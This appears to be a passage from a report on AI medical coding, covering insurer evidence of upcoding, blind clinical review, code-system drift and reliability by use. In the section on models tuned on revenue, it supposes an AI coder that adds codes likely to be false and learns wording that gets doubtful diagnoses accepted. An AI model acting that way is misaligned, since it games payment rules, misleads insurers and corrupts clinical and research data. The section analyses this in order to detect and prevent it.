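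Canada began publishing its ratio in 2007 and excluded most palliative patients from it. Chong, Nguyen and Wilcox (2012), in *Trends in Canadian hospital standardised mortality ratios and palliative care coding 2004–2010*, found that the national ratio fell by almost nine points between 2004–2006 and 2008–2010. Over the same period, the rate of palliative coding, adjusted for patient mix, rose by almost half. When the researchers included the palliative patients, the ratio fell less, and under some assumptions it rose slightly. Coding may therefore account for part of the apparent improvement.

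### Anaemia after childbirth

The most detailed recent case against AI coding comes from the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, a federation of US health insurers. *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, March 2026) examined hospital claims from April 2022 to March 2025 from insurers with about 62 million members. The analysis included only payment groups that come in several levels of severity, and counted an admission as complex if it had a CC or an MCC.

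Complex admissions rose from 46.8 to 59.8 percent at the tenth of hospitals with the largest increase, and from 51.2 to 55.4 percent at the others. Maternity care stood out, mainly because of the code D62. The researchers compared all other hospitals with those where the share of maternity admissions with this code had grown by more than 30 percent. They also counted blood transfusions, a common treatment for severe anaemia.

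| Share of maternity admissions | April–June 2022 | January–March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| High-growth hospitals, D62 | 4.0% | 12.3% |
| High-growth hospitals, transfusion | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Other hospitals, D62 | 7.9% | 8.2% |
| Other hospitals, transfusion | 1.1% | 1.1% |

One insurer then audited a hospital system where D62 had risen from 2.9 to 23.5 percent of maternity admissions between 2022 and 2024, some of the fastest growth in the country. With the help of its own obstetrician, the insurer found that under 20 percent of the cases it reviewed met established clinical criteria for postpartum anaemia.

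Wennberg and colleagues estimate that D62 added $22 million to the cost of maternity admissions over the whole period, but the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *Study suggests AI is boosting hospital billing* gives the same sum for a single year. Wennberg and colleagues also attribute about a fifth of the 9 percent rise in hospital costs per member between 2023 and 2024 to coding intensity. The Association's press release *New BCBSA Research* puts the possible national cost of AI-enabled coding at $663 million for inpatients and at least $1.67 billion for outpatients.

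The Association's September update, *AI tools generated nearly $1 billion in extra costs* (Niasse, 2026), reports that more intense coding added $942 million to its member companies' inpatient costs over 2024 and 2025, compared with 2023. Secondary diagnoses accounted for $653 million of this. Among patients who had major bowel surgery, diagnoses of a partial blockage of the intestine rose by 55 percent between early 2023 and late 2025, and diagnoses of excess acid in the body rose by 33 percent. Anaemia diagnoses also rose, again without an increase in transfusions.

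Others expect the trend to continue. *AI will inflate healthcare costs before lowering them, Oz says* (Hughes, 2026) reports that Mehmet Oz, who runs CMS, predicted AI would "turbocharge" medical billing in the short term. Actuaries at 27 US insurers ranked AI tools that raise providers' revenue as the leading cause of rising costs for 2027 (AJMC, 2026).

### How much of this was AI, and how much was upcoding

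Wennberg and colleagues rely on timing to link AI to the codes, and did not measure whether AI had proposed any of them or which hospitals used it. In surveys they cite, nearly a third of US hospitals used generative AI, and 45 percent of 43 non-profit health systems were testing or using software that codes without a human coder. But earlier studies they also cite found hospitals reporting more severe cases between 2012 and 2019, before these tools existed. According to Bot Mutiny's *BCBSA: Hospital AI Coding Added $942M in Costs* (2026), the Association's Luke Chalker told CNBC that several factors contribute to coding intensity.

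Grouping the hospitals by how fast D62 grew also exaggerates the contrast, because one group will show fast growth whatever the cause. Sorting them by when they began using an AI coder would show whether growth followed adoption.

Hospitals and software companies reply that doctors used to record too little. LaPointe (2026), in *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*, reports that vendors believe their tools correct years of under-documentation. The starting rates partly support this. High-growth hospitals began with D62 in 4.0 percent of maternity admissions, about half the rate elsewhere, so roughly half of their increase only brought them level with the other hospitals. The remaining four percentage points put them well above the others, which catching up can't explain unless the other hospitals were also under-coding.

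The audit fits a mixture of the two explanations. The hospital system gave the code to 23.5 percent of women admitted for maternity care. If the reviewed cases were typical, fewer than a fifth of those women had anaemia by the insurer's criteria, which is at most about 4.7 percent of all maternity admissions. In 2022 only 2.9 percent had received the code, so the hospital system may have missed some real cases at first and then added several false codes for each real one it found. However, Wennberg and colleagues do not report how many cases the insurer reviewed, which criteria it used or whether the obstetrician knew the purpose of the review. The insurer also chose an extreme hospital system, so its result can't be generalised to all high-growth hospitals.

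Transfusion is a poor test of whether a woman had anaemia. Shawn Stack of the Healthcare Financial Management Association argues in its *Payer study* (2026) that doctors often treat postpartum anaemia with iron, medication or observation. If hospitals start to record milder cases correctly, codes will rise much faster than transfusions. Transfusions at the high-growth hospitals also rose by about half, from a very low level.

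The same ambiguity affects figures from a Blue Cross insurer in Tennessee. Marty and Sobel (2026), in *Affordability and medical claims integrity*, report that anaemia diagnoses rose from 4.6 to 7.1 percent of maternity admissions between 2021 and 2025, while the share of diagnosed patients who had a transfusion fell from 8 to 6.5 percent. They summarise this as "more diagnoses, fewer treatments", but their figures imply that the number of diagnosed patients who had a transfusion rose from about 37 to 46 per 10,000 admissions. The share fell only because diagnoses rose faster.

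The cost estimates have a related weakness, because they count any real increase in illness as coding intensity. Wennberg and colleagues compared actual spending in 2024–2025 with what insurers would have spent if the share of complex admissions had stayed at its 2022–2023 level.

The hospitals' evidence is no better at separating sicker patients from added codes. The American Hospital Association argues that patients have become older and sicker, and cites a 5 percent rise in hospitals' case-mix index between 2019 and 2024. That index is calculated from the weights of patients' payment groups, so it can rise when hospitals add codes or when patients get sicker. Ageing is also unlikely to explain why anaemia codes tripled in three years among women giving birth, and only at some hospitals.

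Stack's article also describes a study by the consultancy Trilliant Health of six health systems that had announced they were using AI scribes. Doctors there increasingly billed for more complex office visits. The Trilliant researchers thought fraud unlikely because it would require unrelated hospitals or software companies to conspire, but hospitals don't need to conspire if they buy similar tools and gain from the same codes.

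Both sides have money at stake, and each accepts part of the other's case. Muoio (2026) reports in *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more* that Razia Hashmi, a physician at the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, allows for "an element of correct coding" but considers upcoding more likely. Ericson, who defends the hospitals in her RACmonitor article, agrees that some of them may report this anaemia too often. The figures show convincingly that some hospitals changed how they code it, but not how many of the new codes are false or how many came from AI.

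### How an unjustified code passes

In a hypothetical case, a woman has an uncomplicated caesarean. Her haemoglobin, the protein in red blood cells that carries oxygen, falls slightly, as it commonly does after surgery. She feels well and gets only the usual care. Software flags the laboratory value and shows the physician a yes-or-no prompt about adding "acute blood loss anaemia" to the note. The physician, who has dozens of these prompts to clear, clicks "yes".

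D62 now passes the existence check because it is in the current release, and the rule check because it does not conflict with a caesarean. It also passes the record check because the physician signed the diagnosis and an exact quote supports it. As with an AI scribe's error, the software helped write the evidence for its own code.

The official rules also require that a secondary diagnosis led to evaluation, treatment, tests, a longer stay, or more nursing or monitoring. As Ericson points out, insurers who accept D62 only after a transfusion are therefore stricter than the rules. But the condition is easy to meet, because a hospital can present a repeat blood count as monitoring. Ericson herself would not ask a doctor about anaemia based on routine daily blood counts alone, so the outcome depends heavily on who applies the rule.

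Only the clinical check can catch the code, and even then clinicians disagree about when blood loss amounts to anaemia. According to Bot Mutiny, the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association considers such diagnoses well suited to AI because a single laboratory value can suggest them. An accurate code can also make no difference to the patient. The health economist Christopher Whaley told CNBC that many of the newly captured diagnoses are legitimate, but that some raise the payment without influencing care.

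### Looking for treatment that does not match

A missing treatment is strong evidence against a diagnosis code only if nearly every patient who actually has the condition would have received that treatment. Suppose half of a hospital's codes for a condition are false, and patients with false codes never get the treatment.

| Real patients who get the treatment | Chance that an untreated patient's code is false |
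|---|---|
| 15% | 54% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 95% | 95% |

Transfusion is so uncommon a treatment that its absence raises the suspicion only from 50 to 54 percent. Acute stroke is a much better candidate, because nearly everyone who has one goes to hospital. In audits of Medicare Advantage, the HHS Office of Inspector General has looked for patients with a stroke diagnosis from a doctor's visit but none from a hospital that year. The records did not support most of the diagnoses it reviewed in this and similar high-risk groups. Often the patient had had a stroke in the past and the doctor had coded it as a new one.

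Measurements can be as useful as treatments for checking a code. In 2023 the insurer Cigna paid $172 million to settle federal allegations, including that it had reported morbid obesity for patients whose body mass index was below 35, too low for the diagnosis. For anaemia, a reviewer could compare haemoglobin before and after delivery, the recorded blood loss, and any prescription for iron. If more patients receive the code but their typical haemoglobin stays the same, the hospital is probably finding cases it used to miss. If their typical haemoglobin rises towards normal, the hospital has begun to code milder cases, and clinicians have to decide whether these justify the diagnosis.

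Insurers who rely on one visible treatment also create an incentive to give it. If they paid for D62 only after a transfusion, hospitals would stop recording milder anaemia, and a doctor with a borderline patient would have a financial reason to transfuse her.

### Looking for growth that follows the money

Auditors can use fast growth to decide where to look, but the starting level also matters. If neighbouring hospitals are at 8 percent, a rise from 4 to 8 percent needs a different explanation from a rise from 8 to 16 percent. The audited hospital system in the Blue Cross analysis was suspicious on both counts because its rate rose from below 3 percent to 23.5 percent.

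The payment rules allow a sharper test, similar to Dafny's. D62 raises the payment for a caesarean only if the patient has no other CC or MCC. A tool that is just better at recognising anaemia should add the code about as readily for women who already have one. If nearly all the growth is among women for whom D62 changes the payment, then payment has influenced the search for anaemia.

That would still not prove the codes false. A hospital might have its staff review only the records where adding a diagnosis would raise the payment, and every diagnosis they add might be correct. But the resulting data would mislead a researcher, because anaemia would appear to become more common in otherwise healthy women but not in sicker ones.

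### Blind clinical review

Checking whether the codes are true requires clinicians to read records without knowing which codes the hospital assigned, what they paid, or which hospital is under suspicion. The clinicians also need written criteria agreed on beforehand. The sample should include patients without the code, because otherwise reviewers can't detect earlier under-coding.

The figures below are invented for one hospital with 1,000 deliveries a year, but they use the rates of the high-growth hospitals in the Blue Cross analysis.

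| | Hospital under-coded before | Hospital upcodes now |
|---|---|---|
| D62 codes, 2022 and 2025 | 40, then 123 | 40, then 123 |
| Transfusions, 2022 and 2025 | 8, then 12 | 8, then 12 |
| Women who met the criteria, each year | 125 | 45 |
| Real cases without a code, 2022 | 87 | 7 |
| False codes, 2025 | 8 | 80 |

The claims data are identical in the two columns, so an analysis of codes and transfusions alone could not tell them apart, but blind review of a modest sample could. Among 100 patients with the code in 2025, reviewers should find about seven false codes in the first column and 65 in the second. Among 200 patients without the code in 2022, they should find about 18 missed cases in the first column and one or two in the second.

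The review should cover several hospitals that adopted an AI coder at different times, and some that had not yet adopted one. If the system logs its suggestions, reviewers can also compare the false codes the AI proposed with those people chose unaided. That would answer the question about AI that the insurers' figures leave open.

### When insurers lower the codes

Insurers gain from the opposite error, downcoding, in which they pay for a less severe condition or a simpler service than the provider reported. The American Hospital Association accuses some insurers of doing this automatically, without looking at the medical records, and of forcing hospitals into expensive appeals. It says insurers often reverse these decisions on appeal, but gives no rate.

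Marty and Sobel describe how their company in Tennessee handles bills for office visits, which have five levels of complexity. The company looks for providers who bill more than half of their visits at the two highest levels, then reviews their claims. If a clinician finds that the record doesn't support the billed level, the company pays for the level below. Marty and Sobel say the company does not use AI to deny or adjust claims. Between mid-April and the end of 2025, it lowered 13 percent of the claims at the two highest levels, by an average of $31 per adjusted claim.

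Providers appealed only 5 percent of the adjusted claims. They could have accepted the decisions, or an appeal could have cost more than the $31 at stake, so the low appeal rate is weak evidence that downcoding is accurate. The same blind review can test its accuracy if reviewers see a mixture of lowered and unchanged claims without knowing which is which. A specialist who sees unusually difficult patients will also look like an outlier, so a high average should lead to a review and never directly to a lower payment.

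### What happens when a model is tuned on revenue

Vendors advertise how much money their tools bring in. Wennberg and colleagues list examples, including a scribe that its maker credits with an additional $13,000 a year per clinician, and a coding tool that supposedly earns back five times its cost. One hospital system reported 5.1 percent more revenue. These claims don't show how the models were trained, and finding real conditions that coders missed would also raise revenue. But a model trained to increase revenue would learn to favor codes that pay more.

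Let G be the additional payment for a code, p the chance that the code is right, a the chance that the insurer reviews it, and F the hospital's other costs if the insurer rejects it. If reviewers always recognise a false code, then:

expected gain = G − a × (1 − p) × (G + F)

Suppose D62 pays an additional $1,478, as in the earlier example, the insurer reviews 5 percent of codes, and a rejected code costs the hospital another $500. A model optimized for accuracy includes a code if it is more likely right than wrong, while a model optimized for revenue includes it if the expected gain is positive.

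| Code | Chance that it is right | Expected gain | Aiming for accuracy | Aiming for revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D62 | 90% | $1,468 | Include | Include |
| D62 | 10% | $1,389 | Leave out | Include |
| A code that pays nothing | 90% | −$2.50 | Include | Leave out |

The revenue model adds an anaemia code (D62) that has a 10 percent chance of being right. It leaves out a code that is probably right but pays nothing, because a rejection would still cost the hospital money. To make adding D62 unprofitable, the insurer would have to review about 83 percent of such codes, or the other costs of a rejection would have to exceed $31,000. Reviewers also miss some false codes, which strengthens the incentive to add them. A model optimized to save the insurer money would have the opposite bias and would downgrade codes that were probably right.

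A model can acquire this bias without being shown prices, by learning from the codes of a hospital that has for years chosen them to raise its payments. It can also learn the bias from which claims insurers paid. According to Marty and Sobel, some tools already suggest changes to the documentation when a claim resembles ones that insurers have denied. Such a tool may lower the denial rate by learning to help doctors record what they forgot, or by learning which words persuade insurers to accept a doubtful diagnosis.

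Developers can reduce the risk by training on codes from blind clinical review and by leaving payments and denials out of the training signal. They can then check whether the remaining errors tend to raise payment. If 100 of the model's mistakes affect payment and 80 of them raise it, the model has probably learned to favour codes that pay, even if its F1 score is high. A hospital can run the same test on the suggestions its coders see by counting how often the tool proposes adding a code that pays and how often it proposes removing one. A tool that only proposes additions can correct under-coding but will leave existing upcoded diagnoses in place.

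## Keeping codes right when the code system or its use changes

An AI coder can become less accurate without any change to its software because of drift, a change over time in the code system or its use that alters what a code means in the data. Drift can start with the list of codes, the guidelines for applying them, or the habits of the people who code. Checking that a code exists catches only some changes to the list.

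| What changes | Example | Does an existence check catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| The list drops a code | A sprain code, October 2026 | Yes, if the check uses the right release |
| The list turns a code into a heading | 15 codes, October 2026 | Only if the list marks headings |
| The list adds a narrow code beside a broad one | History of a gut infection, October 2026 | No |
| The guidelines change what a code covers | Injuries of unknown intent, October 2015 | No |
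| People use the same code differently | Anaemia after childbirth, where payment may have driven the growth | No |

### Yearly changes to ICD-10-CM

A new release of ICD-10-CM takes effect every October 1. CMS and the National Center for Health Statistics hold public meetings on proposed changes each spring and autumn. The March 2026 meeting covered more than 35 new codes, according to Avalere Health's *ICD-10 C&M Committee 2026 Spring Meeting*. The October 2025 release added 487 codes and deleted 28, according to the American Hospital Association's coding office (AHA, 2025). The next release added 190 and deleted 30. There is no grace period for visits from October 1, according to Physicians Practice's *10 FY 2027 ICD-10 changes that will bounce your claims* (2026).

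Software that only checks whether a code appears in the official file can accept deleted codes. HCC Buddy's *FY2027 ICD-10-CM* (2026) compared the official files and found that only 15 of the 30 deleted codes had disappeared. The other 15 remain as headings, which coders are no longer allowed to report.

When a code system replaces one code with several, nobody can convert old records from the codes alone. In October 2026, three codes that differ by side replaced the single code for the most common cause of heel pain. The old code didn't record the side, so a hospital that wants to convert its records has to go back to the notes. A model that must choose from the new codes may pick left or right even when the note gives neither.

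An earlier split shows how a broad code can hide a trend in one drug. Until October 2020, a single code covered poisoning by fentanyl, tramadol and other synthetic opioids, and health officials used it to estimate fentanyl overdoses. Three codes replaced it that month. Casillas, Scholl and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of trends and usage of ICD-10-CM discharge diagnosis codes for poisonings*, counted emergency visits with these codes in 33 states and Washington, DC. In the year after the split, about 76 percent of the 13,551 visits involved fentanyl. Fentanyl visits grew by 6.1 percent a month, while visits for the other drugs showed no clear trend. Visits for all the drugs combined grew by only 4.8 percent a month, so the old code had probably masked part of the rise in fentanyl visits.

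Converting all the old codes to fentanyl would therefore mislabel about a quarter of the earlier visits if the mix of drugs was the same then, and more if fentanyl was less common. Few emergency departments test for fentanyl on the spot, so the new codes often depend on what the patient or a bystander reported.

### A valid code that covers less than before

A change is hardest to notice when the old code stays in place. Until October 2026, ICD-10-CM had no separate code for a past infection with *Clostridioides difficile*, a bacterium that causes severe diarrhoea. Coders used Z86.19, a personal history of "other infectious and parasitic diseases". The new release adds a specific code, Z86.17, according to Revenue Cycle Advisor's *FY 2027 ICD-10 code sets released* (2026). Z86.19 stays valid under the same name, but "other" no longer includes *C. difficile*.

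Suppose a hospital assigned the code Z86.19 to 200 patients in the year before the change, and 80 of them had a history of *C. difficile*. Suppose also that the same mix of patients arrives the next year.

| | Year before | Year after, correct codes | Year after, AI with old habits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z86.19 | 200 | 120 | 200 |
| Z86.17 | Not available | 80 | 0 |
| Codes that fail the existence check | 0 | 0 | 0 |
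| Wrong codes | 0 | 0 | 80 |

The AI's 80 wrong codes pass the existence check. They may also pass a record check, because the record describes a past infectious disease and the code's description fits it. A reviewer won't see the error without knowing that a better code now exists. Cimino found the same fault with "not elsewhere classified" codes, whose meaning depends on the rest of the list.

The counts are misleading too. Correct coding lowers the Z86.19 count by 40 percent, which looks like a problem, while the outdated AI's count stays at a reassuring 200. A hospital that searches the AI's codes for Z86.17 to find patients at risk of another *C. difficile* infection would find none of the 80.

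### How SNOMED CT retires a concept

SNOMED CT changes more often than ICD-10-CM. SNOMED International now publishes its international edition every month, and countries issue national editions on their own schedules. When editors retire a concept, they mark it inactive but leave it in the files so that software can still interpret old records. An existence check therefore has to include the concept's status as well as its identifier, or it would accept the retired codes that Born and colleagues found in the output of Amazon's system.

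The editors also record why they retired the concept and, where possible, link it to active ones. SNOMED International's *Changes to Components*, part of its guide for editors, lists the reasons and how many replacements each allows. The last column of the table below shows what a hospital can safely do with its old data.

| Reason | Replacements | Converting old data |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate of another concept | Exactly one | Software can convert it |
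| Error in the name that may have changed the meaning | Exactly one | Check which meaning the user intended |
| Ambiguous name | One or more possible meanings | A person must choose, using the record |
| "Other" or "not elsewhere classified" | Usually the broader concept | Software can convert it, but the exclusion is lost |
| Outdated | None, one or several | Depends on the case |
| Meaning unknown | None | Return to the original text |

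Concepts that join two conditions with "and", "with" or "and/or" need particular care. The guide links such a concept to each condition separately and instructs users to record both to keep the original meaning. If the original meant "one or the other", following this instruction automatically could record a disease that nobody diagnosed.

Even a single replacement can change what the data appear to mean. SNOMED International's *Historical Association Reference Sets*, which documents the files that hold these links, shows "Other disorder of the neurohypophysis, NEC" linked to the broader "disorder of posterior pituitary", and "Evans and Lloyd-Thomas syndrome" linked to "normal variation in position". Software that follows the second link reclassifies a patient with a named syndrome as having a normal variant. The new classification may well be medically more accurate, but a researcher counting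 syndromes would no longer count that patient.

Editors can later retire the replacement too. Under the rules in SNOMED International's *REPLACED_BY*, if concept A is replaced by B, and B turns out to be ambiguous between C and D, A also becomes possibly equivalent to C or D. A hospital that overwrote A with B has lost nothing in this case, but one that overwrote B with a guess at C can't undo the guess. It is safer to keep the original identifier and store any conversion beside it.

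### Mapping one code system to another

Hospitals and researchers also have to convert codes between systems. To do this they use a map, a table that links each code in one system to codes in another. Some codes have several matches because the target system makes finer distinctions. For example, ICD-10's "congenital malformation of digestive system" could match SNOMED CT concepts for an anomaly of the digestive system, the digestive tract or a digestive organ.

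Other ICD-10 codes have no match in SNOMED CT. Some ICD-10 categories, such as "abscess, furuncle and carbuncle of nose", group different conditions for counting, and SNOMED CT may have no single concept for the group. ICD-10's "other specified" categories are also hard to match because their meaning depends on exclusion rules that SNOMED CT does not have.

*Mapping the categories of the Swedish primary health care version of ICD-10* measured how closely two people agree when they make such a map. A doctor and an informatics specialist independently matched each of 972 categories to one SNOMED CT concept, or to none. They worked through three randomly chosen sets of about 320 categories each and agreed on new rules after each of the first two. One rule was to avoid concepts that had been copied into SNOMED CT from a classification, even when the wording matched exactly.

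They chose the same concept for 77 percent of the categories overall, rising from 69 percent in the first set to 83 percent in the last. Categories that combine several ICD-10 codes were harder to match, and the last set contained fewer of them, but this explains only about one point of the 14-point rise. The rest could come from the rules or from practice, because there was no comparison pair working without the rules.

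Agreement was much lower, at 23 percent, for the Z categories, which describe reasons for contact with health care rather than diseases. One of them, "person consulting for explanation of investigation findings", does not specify whether the person is a patient, a distinction that SNOMED CT makes. An AI system that converts codes through a map repeats whichever choice the mapper made, and every converted code will pass a check that it exists in the new system.

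The right match also depends on the purpose. A map for payment has to follow billing rules that don't apply to a map for counting diseases. A system that uses a map should therefore record which one.

### The change to ICD-10-CM in October 2015

The largest natural experiment in drift took place on October 1, 2015, when US hospitals and doctors replaced the ninth revision of ICD with the tenth. The number of diagnosis codes rose from about 14,600 to more than 71,000, and only 5 percent of the old codes had a one-to-one match. Ellis, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *Diagnostic Category Prevalence in 3 Classification Systems Across the Transition*, tracked the claims of at least 18 million privately insured people under 65 in every month from 2010 to 2017. In the first month after the switch, 99.8 percent of diagnoses used the new codes.

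Researchers and insurers usually use software that groups codes into categories rather than working with single codes. Ellis and colleagues compared three such groupings. In the one the US health department uses to adjust payments between insurers, 20 of 127 categories immediately rose or fell by at least 20 percent.

| Category | Immediate change | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | +131.5% | The category began to include a common type of heart attack |
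| Diabetes with chronic complications | +92.4% | New codes link diabetes to other conditions |
| Diabetes without complications | −19.1% | The same codes moved patients out of this category |
| Completed pregnancy with complications | −54.5% | The category lost conditions such as breech presentation |

A second grouping of the same claims showed no meaningful change in heart attacks because it had always included the type in question, so the sudden jump to more than double in the first grouping was not a real rise. In the third and broadest grouping, with only 19 chapters, no category changed by as much as 20 percent. Most of the breaks therefore came from decisions about which codes belong in a category, rather than from changes in patients' health.

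Many new codes for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous form of high blood pressure in pregnancy, were available from October 2015, but doctors and coders seldom used them before 2017. A rise in a code's count in those years could reflect growing familiarity with the code as easily as more disease.

Sebastião, Metzger and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of ICD-9-CM to ICD-10-CM coding transition*, found similar breaks in the coding of 274,439 hospital stays for injuries among adults aged 19 to 44 in 12 states. At the changeover, recorded accidental injuries rose, while assaults and injuries of undetermined intent fell. This may be partly because, under ICD-10-CM guidelines, coders should record an injury as accidental when its intent is unknown. An earlier study from Kentucky had linked this rule to a similar rise. A model trained on the older records would keep using the "undetermined" codes for these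 patients, and all of those codes have equivalents in ICD-10-CM.

Sebastião and colleagues mapped the new codes back to old ones to compare injury severity over time, but some new codes matched several old codes of different severity. When they chose the most severe match, the share of severe injuries appeared to jump at the changeover.

Moving to a new revision of a code system doesn't always distort the data. When Canada moved to ICD-10, the recorded rates of serious long-term conditions that researchers use to compare patients' risk changed very little, according to *Implementation of ICD-10 in Canada*. The effect depends on which conditions a user counts and how the new codes group them, so each use of the data needs a separate check.

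### Where the move to ICD-11 stands

The next change of this size will be to ICD-11, which came into effect internationally in January 2022. In May 2026, WHO's *ICD-11 Fact Sheet* (2026) counted 132 countries "at various stages of implementation", some of them very early. A year before, RACmonitor's *ICD-11 in 2025* (2025) had counted only about 45 that had adopted it or begun the transition. PAHO's *Ecuador establishes ICD-11 Transition Committee* (2026) reports that Ecuador set up its national committee in July 2026.

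Germany published a test version of ICD-11 in early 2026 but has no date for official use. The federal agency responsible told Deutsches Ärzteblatt in December that it must first evaluate the effects on payments to hospitals and doctors, quality measures and the distribution of money between health insurers (*ICD-11*, 2026). The 2015 change in the US disrupted the same kinds of use.

The US has not set a date for moving to ICD-11 either. NCVHS (2024), a committee that advises the US health department on health data, urged the department to put one office in charge of ICD-11 immediately. Becerra (2024), then the health secretary, replied that the department would consider this "at the appropriate time". Designers of American systems can expect to keep using ICD-10-CM for now, but records coded today may need an ICD-11 code later.

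### When the code stays the same and its use differs

ICD-10-CM had no code for COVID-19 until U07.1 took effect in April 2020, so a search for that code misses the first patients, even if their records document the disease. After that, the code identified infections much better in some settings than in others.

*Accuracy of COVID-19–Like Illness Diagnoses in Electronic Health Record Data* compared codes with laboratory tests. COVID-19 codes identified 91.6 percent of the hospital patients who tested positive, but only 32.8 percent of those in emergency departments and urgent care. False positives were rare in both settings. *Administrative data ICD-10 diagnostic codes identifies most lab-confirmed SARS-CoV-2 admissions* found the same pattern in Canada and suggests this is probably because emergency patients often go home before their test results arrive, so the doctor writes down something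 else. *Concordance between ICD-10-AM clinical coding and SARS-CoV-2 PCR testing for COVID-19*, an Australian study, cites published figures ranging from 49.2 to 99.5 percent.

This difference can create a false trend. Suppose 2,000 people test positive in one season, half in hospital and half in emergency departments. At the American rates, about 1,244 of them get the code. The next season, another 2,000 people test positive, but the disease is milder and only 200 need a hospital bed. About 774 get the code, so recorded cases fall by 38 percent, although the number of infected patients is the same and every code assigned is correct.

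An AI coder trained on such data can learn that emergency patients with a cough rarely get U07.1. If the laboratory later starts returning results within minutes, that pattern will be out of date, but no change in the code list or the guidelines will alert anyone.

### What drift does to an AI coder

The studies of the 2015 change measured counts and categories, not an AI coder's accuracy from year to year, so they show where errors will arise but not how quickly a given system's accuracy will fall. Ellis and colleagues conclude that predictive models developed on the old codes need refining before use on the new ones.

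New codes affect classifiers most, because a classifier could not output any of the 190 codes introduced in October 2026 without retraining. Retraining helps only once enough examples exist, and some codes from 2015 took more than a year to be used regularly. A language model that generates codes without looking them up has a similar problem, because its training text contains far more uses of the old codes than of the new ones.

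Constrained decoding with the new list will block deleted codes, but it can't teach the model which new codes to choose. If the blocked probability jumps on October 1 for one group of diagnoses, the model would probably still output deleted codes for that group without the constraint.

Retrieval is easier to keep current, because a designer can replace the code list overnight without training anything. If nobody replaces it, the search will keep returning deleted codes and never return new ones. An existence check against the current release catches deleted codes, but not a valid but wrong code, such as Z86.19 where Z86.17 was correct. If the search and the check read the same outdated file, deleted codes pass too. The check should therefore load its own list, selected by date of care, as the software of Hölter and colleagues does.

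Sebastião and colleagues found a failure of this kind in a program that calculates injury severity. The public version recognised only seven-character codes ending in "A", and it used a conversion table from 2016. It assigned a severity of zero to any code it did not recognise. A patient whose serious injury had an unrecognised code therefore appeared to have no injury worth scoring, and the program raised no error. The researchers rewrote it to accept the missing codes. Software should stop or raise a flag when it encounters an unknown code, rather than substitute a number.

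### A maintenance routine

**A system should store the release with each code.** HL7, which publishes a widely used standard for exchanging health data, recommends identifying a SNOMED CT release by an address that includes both the edition and its publication date. For ICD-10-CM, the fiscal year and the date of care are enough. The system should also store the versions of the guidelines, the model and any map it used, because a later reader may need to know which of them produced a strange code.

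**Hospitals should keep the source text.** The notes contain details that the old codes leave out, such as which heel is painful, which drug was involved in an overdose and which infection a patient had in the past. With the notes, a hospital can recode only the affected patients. An evidence span helps to find the right passage, but it can't replace the note because the detail that the new code needs may be in another sentence.

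**Evaluators should rerun a fixed set of test records at every release, after updating the reference codes.** Suppose a system codes 450 of 500 records correctly, including 18 of the 20 that a new release affects. After the release, it gives the same codes as before, and all 20 are now wrong. Its accuracy falls from 90 to 86.4 percent against the updated reference codes, but stays at 90 percent against the old ones because its outdated answers still match them. Even the fall to 86.4 percent is easy to overlook, so evaluators should report the affected records separately, where accuracy drops from 90 percent to zero.

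One test run may not be enough. Norwood noted that the 2027 diagnosis codes came out before the guidelines for using them. A system that passes the test on the new codes in July needs to be tested again when the guidelines appear.

**Tracking how often each code appears can reveal coding problems.** Sebastião and colleagues found that, across 12 states, the share of hospital stays for injury with a code for the cause dropped sharply in December 2017. Only the counts for each hospital showed that the drop came from a single large trauma centre, where more than 98 percent of stays that month had no such code.

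A code that appears about 100 times a month will usually stay between 80 and 120, so a count of 60 is worth investigating. Small counts vary more in proportion to their size, so a code that appears four times a month can drop to zero by chance. For each new code, the hospital should also estimate how often it should appear and investigate if it never does. Of these checks, only this one would reveal the problem behind the steady count of 200 in the *C. difficile* example.

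When a count jumps, adding up the counts for neighbouring codes can narrow down the cause. If Z86.17 and Z86.19 together still come to 200, patients have probably moved from one code to the other. If the total has changed too, the hospital should compare the date of the jump with the dates of changes to the guidelines, the software and the payment rules, and then read a sample of records from before and after the jump.

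## Deciding where coded AI output can be relied on

An AI coder's error rate can be acceptable for one use and too high for another. A wrong diabetes code barely affects a national count, but it can send a healthy person to an eye clinic. Designers need to know what people or software will do with each code, who would notice a mistake, and how long that would take.

| Use | Most harmful error | Who would notice | How soon |
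|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | A false code that raises the payment | An auditor | Often after years |
| Disease surveillance | A change in the error rate | Someone with laboratory data | Months, if anyone compares |
| Research cohort | False members, or missed patients who differ from the rest | A researcher who reads records | Before publication or never |
| Trial recruitment | A missed eligible patient | Probably nobody | Probably never |
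| Decision support | A false or missing diagnosis or allergy | The clinician or the patient | At the next visit, or after an injury |

### Five uses

An AI coder could repeat one billing mistake for years before an auditor found it. HHS OIG's *CMS Potentially Overpaid Medicare Advantage Organizations $462 Million* (2026), an audit by the US health department's inspector general, applied the stroke check described earlier to payments from 2021. The records supported none of the 97 sampled patients' codes, according to the law firm Mintz's *OIG Focuses on Prevention in New Medicare Advantage Risk Adjustment Report* (2026). CMS's own audits are even slower. The last significant sum CMS recovered through them was for payments from 2007, as Ferraina acknowledges in *Update on the Status of Medicare Advantage Risk Adjustment Data Validation Audits* (2026).

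In disease surveillance, a steady error rate has little effect on trends. If an AI coder misses 20 percent of influenza cases every week, the epidemic still appears to peak in the right week. But if the share of missed cases changes, it can create a false trend, as in the COVID-19 example.

When researchers use codes to assemble a cohort, a group of patients to study, both wrongly included and missing patients can distort the results. If the AI mostly misses mild cases, the disease will look more dangerous than it is. In trial recruitment, missing codes are the bigger problem, because a patient without the right code never hears about the trial. False codes waste staff time but do little other harm, because staff check each candidate's record before enrolling anyone.

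Decision support software acts on codes directly. If a penicillin allergy is missing from the list, the doctor gets no warning when prescribing penicillin, and the patient may react within hours. A false allergy entry is less dramatic but can last longer, because doctors will keep choosing other antibiotics and see nothing that makes them doubt it.

### Why most patients flagged for a rare disease can be healthy

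Suppose a health agency runs an AI coder on the records of 100,000 people. The coder finds 95 percent of the people who have a condition and wrongly gives its code to 0.5 percent of those who don't.

| | Type 2 diabetes | A rare disease |
|---|---|---|
| People with the condition | 10,000 | 100 |
| Correctly flagged | 9,500 | 95 |
| Wrongly flagged | 450 | 500 |
| All flagged | 9,950 | 595 |
| Share of flagged people who have the condition | 95% | 16% |

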